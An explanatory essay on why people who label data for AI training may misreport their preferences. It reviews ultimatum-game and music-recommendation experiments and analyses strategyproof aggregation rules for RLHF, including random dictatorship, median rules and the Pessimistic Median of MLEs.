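*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other player, the responder, accepts, both get their shares; otherwise neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. Real responders often reject offers they consider unfair, and participants rejected more of them when they believed an AI was learning from their choices. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change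 their own behavior when training AI*, WashU's article on the study.

### Giving up money to make an AI fair

Two experiments from the year before, reported in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), used the same method. Each participant responded to 24 offers to split \$10, half from an AI and half from another person. The offers ranged from \$1 to \$6, and the researchers counted anything below \$4 as unfair. They told participants in the training group that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session. A webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them in every round. The control group heard nothing about training. The second experiment added a third group, which trained an AI that only other people would face.

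The table shows how much less often each training group accepted offers than the control group did. The differences are in standard deviations, calculated approximately from the paper's test statistics.

| Experiment and group | Unfair offers | Fair offers |
|---|---|---|
| First, training for themselves (110 people) | 0.36 | −0.08 |
| Second, training for themselves (127 people) | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Second, training for others (107 people) | 0.69 | 0.29 |

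The −0.08 could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, the drop for fair offers came mostly from offers of \$4, which are barely fair by the researchers' definition. Whether an offer came from an AI or a person made no detectable difference.

Very little money was at stake. Participants were paid 5% of the amount from one randomly chosen round, so a \$3 offer was worth at most 15 cents. If each offer came up equally often, someone who rejected every unfair one gave up 5 cents on average. People who expected to face the AI themselves could earn this back in the later session, which paid 15%. They came out ahead if their training raised their average share there by more than 33 cents of the \$10. People who trained the AI for others could not earn the money back, yet they rejected unfair offers about as often. Treiman and colleagues note that people generally accept more unfair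 offers when the stakes are higher, so the effect might shrink if fairness cost dollars instead of cents.

According to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, the results were much the same in a version where participants learned that nobody in the study would face the AI they trained. This counts against the explanation that these participants hoped others would return the favor by training a fair AI for them.

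The webcam icon may also have made people feel watched. The researchers still found the effect after removing the icon, according to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, a reprint of a newspaper report on the 2024 study. Even without the icon, people who know they are in a study of AI training may want to set a good example.

Participants came back two or three days later, and this time the researchers told them they were no longer training an AI. Those who had trained one before kept rejecting unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that about five minutes of training had formed a habit. A developer therefore can't count on former trainers to behave normally once they are told that training is over. These rejections also don't look strategic, since they no longer taught the AI anything.

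### False reports and opinions about AI

Whether these people misreported depends on what the developer wants to learn from their answers. A participant might normally accept \$3 but refuse it when an AI is learning from her. If the developer wants to know how an AI should divide money, her refusal expresses a sincere opinion. Kleine Buening and colleagues' framework would count it as honest, because a labeler's utility in that framework depends on how the trained model behaves. But if an employer uses the same data to find the lowest wage applicants will take, her refusal misleads the program about what she would accept, to her benefit.

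Good behavior can also make poor training data. Treiman gives the example of people who drive especially carefully because they are training a self-driving car. In St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that always drove perfectly might be more dangerous than one that drove like everyone else.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested whether trainers calculated their own advantage. In three experiments, the AI learned to respond to proposals rather than make them. Some participants trained it to answer the proposals they would make themselves in a later session. If such a participant accepts an offer of \$2, she earns \$2 now and teaches the AI to accept low offers, so she may be able to keep \$8 later. If she refuses, she gives up the \$2 and teaches the AI to reject low offers.

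Participants still rejected unfair offers. The researchers infer that people relied more on intuition than on deliberation. Kool had suggested something similar about the 2024 study in the WashU article, that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". The result is hard to explain as selfish strategy, but it also fits people who sincerely believe that an AI should refuse an unfair deal, even when they lose by it themselves.

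*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) describes an experiment in which self-interest mattered more. Participants' choices trained an algorithm that affected the payoffs of a later group. Knowing this made people choose equal outcomes more often, but only when the algorithm's future choices might also harm them. In Treiman and colleagues' experiments, people rejected unfair offers at their own expense even when they would never face the AI. One possible reason for the difference is that rejecting an unfair offer also punishes whoever made it, which people may find satisfying whether or not an AI is learning.

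People also behave differently when they share responsibility for the training. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each person's decisions counted in training an algorithm. When responsibility was spread more widely, people chose less generously and the resulting models favored selfish decisions. The researchers say changes in incentives do not explain this. A labeler who knows she is one of thousands may therefore feel less need to set an example than one who thinks she is training the AI alone.

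### Consent forms that few people read

Trainers in the 2023 experiments saw a reminder of the AI in every round, while a website may mention it only once, in a notice. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) examined three ways that asking for consent could change the data. People who agree to training may differ from those who refuse. Knowing about the training may change how people behave, or they may change their behavior only if they read how the AI will use their data.

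The first of two experiments varied whether participants could opt in to training and whether they could read about how their choices would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, but most did not read the information. Those who read it rejected more unfair offers, while those who opted in without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. The second experiment compared short and detailed explanations. People spent about the same time reading each, and their behavior changed by a similar amount.

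Treiman and colleagues conclude that disclosure changes the data only when people engage with it. But people chose whether to read the disclosure, and those who cared most about fairness may have been the most curious. Comparing readers with non-readers therefore can't separate the effect of the text from existing differences between the two groups. A fairer test would compare everyone who had the chance to read it, including the many who ignored it, with everyone who didn't have the chance, though the effect would then look smaller. The paper is recent, and the CDM Lab, Kool's research group, lists it as submitted rather than published.

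A developer who collects data with consent gets most of it from people who behave normally and some from people who are trying to teach the AI something or whose standards differ from everyone else's. She can't tell the two groups apart unless she records who read the notice.

### Listeners who steer their recommendations

Treiman got the idea for her experiments from her own social media feed, where she swipes quickly past some videos so that the algorithm will show her fewer like them. Cen and colleagues tested for this kind of behavior in an experiment with a music player. Only strategic listeners, not naive ones, should behave differently depending on what they believe about the algorithm and whether they expect later recommendations.

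The analysis covered 657 people, each of whom listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip them. The player chose songs at random from the same pool for everyone, so differences in behavior could not come from better or worse recommendations. The researchers told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population.

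Before the second session, some participants learned that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest received no such information. People who thought likes mattered most rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 among those who thought listening time mattered most. When people expected personal recommendations, they gave about 3.6 more likes and dislikes and made about 3 more quick skips per session, and they spent less time on each song.

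Participants may simply have done what they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call an experimenter demand effect. If someone hears that the algorithm watches likes, she may take it as a request to use the like button. Cen and colleagues give three reasons why this can't explain everything:

- Each participant saw only one version of the message about recommendations, and it gave no hint about which behavior the algorithm tracked. It still changed what people did, including how often they paused or moved around within a song.
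- People who heard that listening time mattered used about three fewer likes and dislikes than those who heard nothing, although their instructions didn't mention likes.
- Younger and older people responded differently to the same message. The prospect of recommendations added 5.6 quick skips among people under 35 but only 1.3 among older people.

The second reason is the most persuasive, although people watching the clock might also forget about the buttons. Cen and colleagues also found no clear sign that information about the algorithm had more effect on participants who expected recommendations, as it should have if people used the like button more in order to get better songs. They describe this as surprising and suggest that participants already believed, from using other platforms, that likes matter more than listening time. Habit could also explain it, because someone used to steering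 Spotify may do the same in a study that offers her nothing in return.

The experiment shows that people adapt their feedback to the algorithm, but it doesn't show that the feedback is false. A listener who presses "like" on twice as many songs when she hears that likes count may enjoy all of them. Even so, a platform can easily misread this feedback. If it tests a new algorithm and users press "like" more often, it may conclude that they prefer the new recommendations when they are trying to correct them.

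Clearer cases of misreporting come from the follow-up survey. One participant hated a song by the punk band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk music, explaining that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Another clicks "like" on YouTube videos she doesn't enjoy and "dislike" on ones she does, to stop the site from working out her tastes. Both give ratings that contradict their opinion of the item, though the first is trying to help the algorithm and the second to confuse it.

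The estimate that nearly half of respondents strategize on real platforms is imprecise. Respondents were asked whether they ever "talk" to an algorithm or "hide" things from it, and were given examples. ChatGPT then sorted their answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47% as definite strategizing, 28% as none and 25% as unclear, but the first figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The definite cases could also include people who had steered a feed only once or twice. The survey is therefore good evidence that people strategize, but much weaker evidence of how often this affects the data.

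### How much is strategy and how much is noise

Most people probably don't strategize much, because steering a feed takes effort and foresight. A user has to guess what the algorithm tracks and give up something she would enjoy now for an improvement she may never notice. In Cen and colleagues' experiment, the prospect of recommendations added 4.7 likes and dislikes for frequent users of music services but only 1.5 for people who rarely used them, and the smaller figure is compatible with no effect. Most people in the consent experiment didn't read how the AI would use their choices, and the trainers who taught an AI to refuse low offers ignored their own financial interest.

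Carelessness may therefore distort training data more than strategy does. Suppose every labeler prefers one answer to another by a reward gap of 1, so that honest labels favor it 73% of the time. If a fifth of the labels come from people who click at random, that figure falls to 68% and the fitted gap falls to 0.78. If instead one labeler in twenty always picks the answer she prefers, the figure rises to 74% and the gap to 1.07. In this example, random clicking changes the estimated gap about three times as much. Labelers who have no settled opinion, and would answer differently tomorrow, have an effect similar to that of random clickers.

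Random clicking pulls every comparison toward 50%, which leaves the better answer ahead. Strategic labelers who share a goal shift the results in the same direction, so they can change which answer wins. Collecting more labels makes the random error easier to estimate but doesn't cancel this shared bias. Even if noise is the larger problem in most datasets, strategic labeling can matter more when two answers are close.

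Showing labelers the same pair of answers twice would help to measure noise, because careless or undecided labelers will often contradict themselves. Careful and strategic labelers will both answer consistently, so a developer can't infer a motive from consistency alone. To detect strategic answers, the developer would have to vary what labelers believe about the training, as these experiments did. Strategic answers should change depending on whether labelers think they are training a model, while random mistakes should be equally common either way.

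Even then, a change might come from a sincere opinion about how an AI should behave, as it may have in the ultimatum game. In a sharper test, the developer would truthfully tell labelers what other labelers tend to prefer. A strategic labeler may then change her answers, just as Ben's best report depended on Ana's. Labelers who answer honestly, follow a habit or click at random have no such reason to change theirs. The developer would still need to check that labelers weren't just copying the majority, which would move their answers toward other people's, whereas strategic exaggeration would move them away.

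None of these experiments included paid labelers comparing a language model's answers, so they don't show whether such labelers misreport strategically. Paid labelers differ from the participants in ways that could matter. They always know that they are training an AI, often follow a developer's written instructions, and may lose work if their answers look unusual. They also seldom know what other labelers want, and most of the profitable lies require that knowledge. On the other hand, Treiman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people cheated more when reporting coin toss results to a machine than to a person.

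A small amount of strategic labeling would be hard to detect. In the example where one labeler in twenty always marks her favorite, the share of labels for that answer rises by 1.3 percentage points. The developer could look for this change by comparing labelers who know how their answers will be used with labelers who don't. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the developer would need about 17,000 labels from each group, and more if each person supplied many of them.

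## The cost of requiring that honesty always pays

Because strategic labels are hard to detect, a developer may prefer a strategyproof training rule, under which nobody can gain by misreporting. Such rules exist, but when people can have any preferences, every known one sometimes produces very bad outcomes for the group. This problem carries over from voting theory.

### Why almost any vote can be manipulated

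Ana, Ben and Cara are choosing one of three styles, A, B or C, for a shared assistant. They vote between A and B, and then between the winner and C.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cara | C | A | B |

If everyone votes honestly, A beats B and then loses to C, Ana's last choice. If Ana votes for B in the first round, B beats A and then C, so she gets her second choice. Changing the order only changes who can gain by voting dishonestly. If B faces C first, A wins under honest voting, and Ben does better by voting for C in the first round.

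Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that this problem is almost unavoidable. Their theorem covers rules that pick one option from people's rankings without using chance. If people can have any ranking and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorial, meaning that they always pick one fixed person's favorite. Honesty is also safe under what voting theorists call a duple, a rule that lets only two options ever win, such as a majority vote between A and B.

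Allowing randomness adds a few more strategyproof rules. A unilateral rule uses only one person's report and gives her the best item on a fixed menu, which can include lotteries such as "A or B on a coin toss". In 1977, Gibbard showed that every strategyproof rule for turning rankings into lotteries is a mixture of unilateral and two-option rules, where the designer draws one of these rules at random with chances that don't depend on anyone's report. If the mixture must also pick any option that everyone ranks first, only random dictatorship remains, which draws one person by a fixed lottery and picks her first choice. In 1978, Gibbard extended the result to reports other than rankings.

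### From votes to demonstrations and trained models

Fickinger and colleagues apply Gibbard's 1978 theorem to robots by treating each possible trajectory as an option and each demonstration as a vote. A task with a fixed number of steps has finitely many trajectories, so a program that turns demonstrations into a robot's behavior is a voting rule covered by the theorem. They conclude that every strategyproof program is a mixture of unilateral and two-option rules, which they consider unacceptable. Their own solution avoids the theorem by having people live with the results of what they demonstrate, so that they lose something by lying.

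In RLHF, the options are the policies, or trained models, that training could produce. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider a single prompt with $m$ possible answers, so choosing a model that always gives the same answer amounts to choosing that answer. Each answer has its own feature, and a labeler's weight on that feature is her reward for the answer. Her reward is 1 for her favorite, $1-\delta$ for her second choice, where $\delta$ is tiny, and $\delta(m-j)$ for her $j$-th choice after that. Any ranking can be turned into rewards this way, so a strategyproof training method would also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, it must be a dictatorship or a two-option rule.

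Suppose there are ten labelers and the method always follows the first. Her favorite is the answer the other nine rank last, and her second choice is their favorite. The method picks an answer worth 1 in total to the labelers, although her second choice is worth almost 10. A two-option rule can do even worse, because if there are at least four answers, all ten labelers might rank the two possible winners in the bottom two places, and the total is then close to zero.

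With $k$ labelers, a strategyproof method can therefore fall to $1/k$ of the best total welfare. In the paper, this appears as a loss in average welfare of at least $(k-1)/k$ (Theorem 3.5) and as a ratio of at most $1/k$ (Corollary 3.6). More data would not help, because the argument holds even if the method is given every reported reward exactly. According to the abstract, any strategyproof algorithm "must perform k-times worse than the optimal policy", but this is true for the least favorable set of preferences, not in general.

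### A gap in the proof for random answers

The proof for models that choose their answers at random is incomplete. It assumes that a strategyproof rule must be a mixture of dictatorships and two-option rules, but Gibbard's theorem, as Fickinger and colleagues quote it, allows the mixture to include any unilateral rule, not only dictatorships.

The difference matters in the proof's example. Ten labelers each have a different favorite answer, but they share a second choice worth almost 1 to each of them. A dictatorship gets a total of about 1 out of 10. A rule that draws a labeler at random and tosses a coin between her top two answers gets about 5.5, because it picks the shared answer half the time. The labeler has no reason to lie, since no other pair is worth more to her.

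A different example restores the bound. If each labeler has two favorites that nobody else values, and the shared answer comes third but is still worth almost 1, the coin-toss rule never picks the shared answer and its total falls to about 1. The same approach works against other unilateral rules. If a rule treats all answers alike, it can't make an honest labeler's hundredth choice more likely than any of the 99 she ranks above it, so that choice has at most a 1% chance of being picked. If the shared answer is everyone's hundredth choice, the total is at most about 1.09 out of 10. This example needs 991 different answers, which a language model can easily produce.

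Even this repair doesn't cover every training method. Gibbard's theorems apply when people choose from a finite set of possible reports, such as rankings, while RLHF can respond to any strength of preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that nobody has fully described the strategyproof rules for people who care about expected utility, even with finitely many options. The $1/k$ bound is therefore proven for models that always give the same answer, but not yet for every model that randomizes its answers.

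### Which preferences people can have

The rule "use the lower of the two reports" for Ana and Ben's assistant is strategyproof, has no dictator, and can produce any length from 0 to 10. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule out this combination because some rankings can't occur here. For example, someone whose ideal length is 4 always prefers 6 to 10, since 6 is closer to her ideal.

Tasks with several steps can rule out rankings too. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara share a robot that cleans the kitchen or the bathroom in the morning, and the hall or the stairs in the afternoon. Each person's total reward is the sum of her rewards from the two steps. Someone who likes kitchen-then-hall best must rank bathroom-then-stairs last, because it gives her the option she likes less at both steps. Only 8 of the 24 rankings of the four schedules can occur.

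If the robot does what most people demonstrated at each step, honesty is a dominant strategy for all three people. This rule is neither unilateral nor limited to two outcomes. Fickinger and colleagues also assume that rewards add up over steps, so their impossibility result doesn't hold for every task. It holds for a task with one step and at least three options, where people can rank the options in any order.

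Wojtowicz and colleagues use the same kind of structure for language models. In their framework, a model answers many questions, each with two possible answers, and a person's utility is linear in fixed features of the answers, so her total utility is a sum over the questions. They prove that a rule is strategyproof exactly when each person gets her favorite item from a menu that depends only on the other people's reports. In the robot example, if Ben and Cara both demonstrate the kitchen, Ana's menu for the morning contains only the kitchen. If they disagree, it contains both rooms. Her own demonstration never changes the menu, so she has no reason to misreport.

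These extra rules depend on the features and available choices ruling out enough rankings, which linear utilities alone don't guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume linear utilities, but they give each answer its own feature and let the model choose among many answers to one prompt, so every ranking can still occur.

### Ninety-nine weak preferences against one strong one

Even with linear utilities, random dictatorship can lose most of the welfare that a model could provide. Suppose 99 people prefer answer A to answer B by 0.01 each, and one person prefers B by 10. If everyone's less preferred answer is worth zero to them, A is worth 0.99 in total and B is worth 10. Random dictatorship with equal chances picks A 99% of the time, so its expected total is

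$$0.99 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 10 = 1.08,$$

or 10.8% of the best total. A majority vote does slightly worse, because it always picks A.

A rule that added up the reported strengths would pick B if everyone were honest. But any one of the 99 could switch the result to A by claiming a preference of 9.1 instead of 0.01. The developer could also give the one person a much larger chance in the lottery, but she would have to choose that person before seeing the reports, without knowing who feels strongly.

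If no reward is negative, random dictatorship with equal chances always gets at least $1/k$ of the best total. Each person has a $1/k$ chance of being the dictator, and she then gets at least as much as she would from the best compromise. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare differently, as the gain over a model that picks between the two answers by coin toss. In this example, always answering B does 4.5 better than the coin toss, and random dictatorship does 4.4 worse.

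Every random dictatorship can provably lose almost all of the attainable gain on this scale, however the designer sets the lottery. Suppose Ana and Ben face two yes-or-no questions. Ana prefers "yes" by 1.1 on the first question and by 0.9 on the second. Ben prefers "no" by 0.9 on the first and by 1.1 on the second. The best model answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, for a total gain of 0.2 over coin tosses. Neither of them would choose this model, because Ana would answer "yes" twice and Ben "no" twice. With either as dictator, a gain of 0.1 on one question cancels a loss of 0.1 on the other, so any lottery between them gains nothing.

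### Losses measured on real preferences

These examples are deliberately extreme. To see what happens with real preferences, Wojtowicz and colleagues took four sets of human choices and estimated each person's preferences from that person's answers. People had chosen which patient should get a kidney, which organization should get donated food, which language model response was better, and whom to save in a trolley problem. The table shows how much of the best possible gain over coin tosses is lost under random dictatorship when everyone has an equal chance of being picked.

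| Choices | Welfare loss | Average majority margin | Loss if all splits and strengths were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 34% |
| Language model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 | 40% |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 | 48% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 59% |

The majority margin is the share of people who favor the more popular answer minus the share who favor the other. A margin of 0.66 means a split of 83% to 17%, so a randomly drawn person gives the majority's answer 83% of the time. The last column shows what the loss would be, $1-M$, if every question had the same margin $M$ and everyone felt equally strongly. The actual losses are smaller because people agreed more on the questions that mattered most to total welfare.

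These losses are far from the worst case. For the language model responses, which came from 2,387 people, random dictatorship kept 74% of the attainable gain. A guarantee of $1/k$ would be only 0.04%, though on the scale without coin tosses. Wojtowicz and colleagues explain that these datasets generally did not have a minority with strong preferences and a nearly indifferent majority. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features were good and differed over how much each one mattered. In the other two datasets, they disagreed more about whether a feature was good or bad. When choices were nearly deterministic, random dictatorship also spread welfare more evenly than ordinary RLHF or a model that maximized total welfare. Some people in the language model data still did worse than they would have from coin tosses.

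The estimates capture broad disagreement better than extreme intensity. A person with a reward gap of 5 picks her favorite 99.3% of the time, and a person with a gap of 10 picks it 99.995% of the time. Participants in the food study answered 45 questions each, far too few to tell the two apart, and the fitting method also penalizes large estimates. A minority who cared as much as the one person in the example could therefore look only moderately committed.

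Estimation errors probably also inflate the 41.8% loss found in the trolley data. In a sample of 200 people from that dataset, the fitted preferences correctly predicted only 60% of the choices not used in the fitting, so some of the apparent disagreement between people is probably noise.

The table also compares random dictatorship with a model trained on honest reports of how strongly people feel, which a developer may never get. Suppose all labelers exaggerate by always marking their favorite. Under the assumptions of Wojtowicz and colleagues, and if each labeler supplies the same share of the labels on every question, pooled RLHF then amounts to random dictatorship and loses the same amount of welfare as the table shows. A developer who expects that much exaggeration loses no welfare by choosing random dictatorship over pooled RLHF.

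## Aggregation rules that weaken the incentive to misreport without payments

Random dictatorship gives no one a reason to lie, but it never picks a compromise that is nobody's favorite. Better rules exist when people's preferences have a known structure, most simply when they concern a single setting on a line. Suppose three people share an assistant whose tone runs from 0 (formal) to 1 (casual), and their ideals are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the assistant averages honest reports, the tone is 0.53, and the third person can raise it to 0.57 by reporting 1. If it uses the median, the tone is 0.5 whether she reports 0.9 or 1. She can move the median only by reporting less than 0.5, which takes the tone further from her ideal. The person in the middle has no reason to misreport because the median is already her ideal.

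This argument requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one ideal and likes a setting less the further it lies from that ideal on either side. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that ask people only for their ideals. Suppose such a rule is strategyproof, treats everyone alike, and never picks a setting when everyone prefers another. He showed that it must be a median of the reports and some fixed ballots, fewer than the number of people, which the designer adds in advance. "Use the lower of the two reports", the rule for Ana and Ben's assistant, is the median of their reports and a fixed ballot at 0. A fixed ballot at 5 would give them 5 instead of 4, and still neither could gain by misreporting. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proved versions of Moulin's results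 for any set of points on the line, so the approach also works for a menu of a few fixed tones.

The median does not depend on how far people's ideals are from it. If 51 people want 0 and 49 want 1, the median is 0. If each person's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and her ideal, the total loss is 49 at the median and about 25 at the average.

### Why the median fails with several features

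Labelers for a language model report how much they value each feature of an answer, and the developer could take the median weight for each feature. The table uses the two answers from the earlier example, in which labeler 1 cancels labeler 2's influence. Answer $a$ has 1/2 unit each of detail and friendliness, and answer $b$ has 3/4 unit of detail and no friendliness.

| | Weight on detail | Weight on friendliness | Reward for $a$ | Reward for $b$ |
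|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 1 | 1 | **1.00** | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.50 | **2.25** |
| Labeler 3 | 3 | 2 | **2.50** | 2.25 |
| Median if all are honest | 3 | 1 | 2.00 | **2.25** |
| Median if labeler 1 reports (1, 2) | 3 | 2 | **2.50** | 2.25 |

Labeler 1 prefers $a$, but honest reports produce $b$. The median gives detail more weight than she does, so she compensates by overstating how much she likes friendliness. Her utility rises from 0.75 to 1, while the group's total falls from 5.25 to 5. The lie works because the friendlier answers available are also less detailed.

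A cleverer median can't solve this in general, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies when people can rank the answers in any order.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a model can set the average level of each feature anywhere from −1 to 1, independently of the others. The best model then sets a feature to 1 if its weight is positive and to −1 if it is negative, so the size of the weight makes no difference. With an odd number of labelers, the median weight is positive exactly when most of their weights are. The median rule therefore amounts to a separate majority vote on whether each feature is good or bad, and it is strategyproof if the developer knows everyone's weights exactly.

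A developer who has only labels must estimate the weights. The Pessimistic Median of MLEs, named after the maximum likelihood estimates it uses, does this in five steps:

1. For each labeler $i$, it finds the weights $\hat\theta_i$ that make her own labels most probable.
2. It forms a confidence set around $\hat\theta_i$, containing the weights that remain plausible given her labels.
3. It takes one plausible set of weights from each labeler and finds the median for each feature. Doing this for every combination gives a set of possible medians.
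4. For each model it could deploy, it computes the average reward under the least favorable of these medians.
5. It returns the model with the highest worst-case reward.

The confidence set in the second step contains every $\theta$ that satisfies

$$\sqrt{(\theta-\hat\theta_i)^\top \Sigma_i (\theta-\hat\theta_i)} \le f, \qquad f \approx \sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of labelers, $n$ the number of labels from each, and $\delta$ the accepted chance of error. The matrix $\Sigma_i$ records how much the answers that labeler $i$ compared differ in each feature. The set is narrow in directions where those answers differ a lot.

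Estimation error gives labelers a small reason to exaggerate. Suppose there is one feature, and three labelers have true weights of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.7. The algorithm estimates each weight to within 0.2, so the second labeler's weight could be between −0.1 and 0.3, and so could the median. Setting the feature to 1 could give as little as −0.1, and setting it to −1 could give as little as −0.3, so the algorithm sets it to 0. If the second labeler exaggerates enough to make her whole range clearly positive, the possible medians run from 0.2 to 0.6, so the algorithm sets the feature to 1 and she gains 0.1. A labeler with a much larger weight would gain nothing by exaggerating, because her range would already be positive.

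Such exaggeration reduces social welfare here, which Kleine Buening and colleagues argue can't happen. The three true weights average −0.07, so raising the feature from 0 to 1 lowers average welfare by 0.07.

### How many labels the guarantees require

According to the paper's main theorem, the most that labeler $i$ can gain by lying is

$$c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \kappa_i = \max_\pi \sqrt{x_\pi^\top \Sigma_i^{-1} x_\pi},$$

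where $c$ is a constant and $x_\pi$ lists the average features of the answers that model $\pi$ gives. In words, the possible gain grows with the number of features and shrinks as each labeler provides more labels. Halving it takes four times as many.

The coverage term, $\kappa_i$, is large when some possible model differs from the others in ways that the labeler's comparisons rarely tested. Suppose there are two features, and the answers in each pair differ by 0.5 in both, in directions that vary independently. Then $\kappa_i$ is 2.8. If the answers differ in the second feature in only one pair out of 100, $\kappa_i$ rises to 20, and the developer needs about 50 times as many labels for the same guarantee. This guarantee needs good coverage of every model, because a false report could push training toward any of them, whereas ordinary guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset need good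 coverage only of the best model. A labeler can't change $\kappa_i$, since the developer chooses the comparisons.

Under the paper's formula, the constant is about 30 times larger when the maximum reward is 5 than when it is 1, because choices reveal very little about the size of a large reward gap.

Real datasets fall well short of these requirements. The language model data that Wojtowicz and colleagues use has 15 features and an average of 57 comparisons per person. Even ignoring the constant, the coverage term and the logarithm, the bound is $\sqrt{15/57}$, or 0.51. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 6,000 comparisons from each person.

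The second guarantee concerns welfare. If everyone is honest, the loss in average welfare compared with the best model is at most

$$c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + c\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the labelers' data cover the best model, for whichever labeler's data cover it worst. The first part is the loss from using a median instead of an average, and the second comes from estimation error. Because of the factor $k$, doubling the number of labelers requires four times as many labels from each to keep the second part from growing. The proof gets this factor by adding up everyone's errors. A tighter bound may be possible, since the median weight on a feature can't move by more than the largest single error.

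The first part has a more serious problem, because its proof assumes that the median of the labelers' weights approaches their average as more labelers join. That is true if the weights are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in general. Suppose 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it 4. The best model gives the feature the average weight, 1, but the algorithm gives it the median, −1, however many labelers there are. The claim that the method converges to the best model therefore needs an extra assumption about how people's preferences vary.

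### A lie that exploits the algorithm's caution

The proof of the bound on the gain from lying also has a gap. It treats each feature separately, but a confidence set can link features, and a labeler can use this link.

Suppose the model can set detail and friendliness independently from −1 to 1. Labeler 1 doesn't care about detail and gives friendliness a weight of −1. Labeler 2 gives each feature a weight of 3. Labeler 3 compared answers that nearly always differed in both features together, so her labels show that her two weights add up to 2 but not what each weight is. They could be anything from (3, −1) to (1, 1).

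If labeler 1 is honest, the possible medians are exactly labeler 3's possible weights. The algorithm sets both features to 1, which guarantees a reward of 2 however the weight is divided between them, and labeler 1's utility is −1. If she instead labels as though she gave detail a weight of 3, the median weight on detail is certain to be 3, but the median weight on friendliness could still be anything from −1 to 1. The algorithm then makes the safest choice, setting detail to 1 and friendliness to 0, and her utility rises to 0.

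Labeler 1 gains 1 even if she provides so many labels that the theorem's bound is close to zero. More labels from everyone would narrow labeler 3's range, but labeler 1 would gain just as much if labeler 3's weights were correspondingly small.

A developer could close this gap by giving each labeler a separate interval for each feature. If the intervals contain the true weights, a labeler can gain at most the combined width of her own intervals. The algorithm would be more cautious because separate intervals allow some combinations of weights that her labels rule out.

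### What the model must be able to do

The assumption that a model can set every feature independently is demanding. Kleine Buening and colleagues express it by requiring that the average features of all possible models form a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension per feature. With 15 features, the model must be able to reach all 32,768 corners of the box, where every feature is at its highest or lowest level. If detail and brevity are both features, no model can maximize both. A developer could choose features that conflict less, but might then leave out something that people care about.

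This assumption also lets the method avoid the $1/k$ limit on strategyproof training. The proof of that limit gives each answer its own feature, so the feature levels are the probabilities of giving each answer. Because these probabilities must add up to 1, raising one lowers another, and the possible models don't form a box.

### Voting on each question separately

Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that faces a known set of questions, each with two possible answers, and have people vote on answers instead of features. For each question, the developer chooses a rule that turns votes into a probability of giving each answer. An extra vote for an answer must never make it less likely, and a unanimous vote must decide the question. The rules can otherwise differ between questions, so a developer might use a simple majority for questions about tone but require a two-thirds majority before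 the model gives risky advice.

Their Theorem 2 states that every such system is strategyproof. A person's vote on one question affects only that question's term in her total utility. Voting for the answer she prefers can raise that term but never lower it, so honest votes make every term as large as she can make it. The result holds however the features of the answers are linked, because the model never has to set them separately.

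The theorem applies only to questions with exactly two answers, while a chatbot can reply in countless ways. It also assumes that the developer knows how each person would vote. Nobody can vote on every question a chatbot will face, so a model fitted to each person would have to predict most of their votes. In the language model data, linear models of this kind correctly predicted 74.5% of the choices they had not been fitted to. Some of the errors reflect people's own inconsistency, but many of the predicted votes would probably be wrong.

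### One model in place of a lottery

Random dictatorship is a special case of this voting system, in which the probability of an answer equals its share of the vote. One way to run it is to train a separate model for each person and draw one at random. Theorem 3 of Wojtowicz and colleagues shows that a single model can usually give each person the same expected utility as that draw.

A person's utility depends only on how much of each feature the model delivers on average, which the paper calls the model's impact. If $\alpha_z$ is the difference in features between the two answers to question $z$, a model with weights $\theta$ has impact

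$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\alpha_z\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_z^\top\theta}}-\frac12\right)\right].$$

The developer works out the average impact of everyone's favorite models and solves for the weights that produce it.

For example, suppose the only feature is detail. One answer has 1 more unit of detail than the other in half of the questions, and 2 more in the rest. Two people like detail and one dislikes it. Random dictatorship gives the more detailed answer two-thirds of the time on every question, for an impact of $\frac12(1+2)\times\frac16 = 0.25$. A single model with a weight of about 0.42 on detail has the same impact. It gives the more detailed answer 60% of the time when the difference is 1 and 70% when it is 2. These probabilities differ from those under random dictatorship, but everyone's expected utility is the same.

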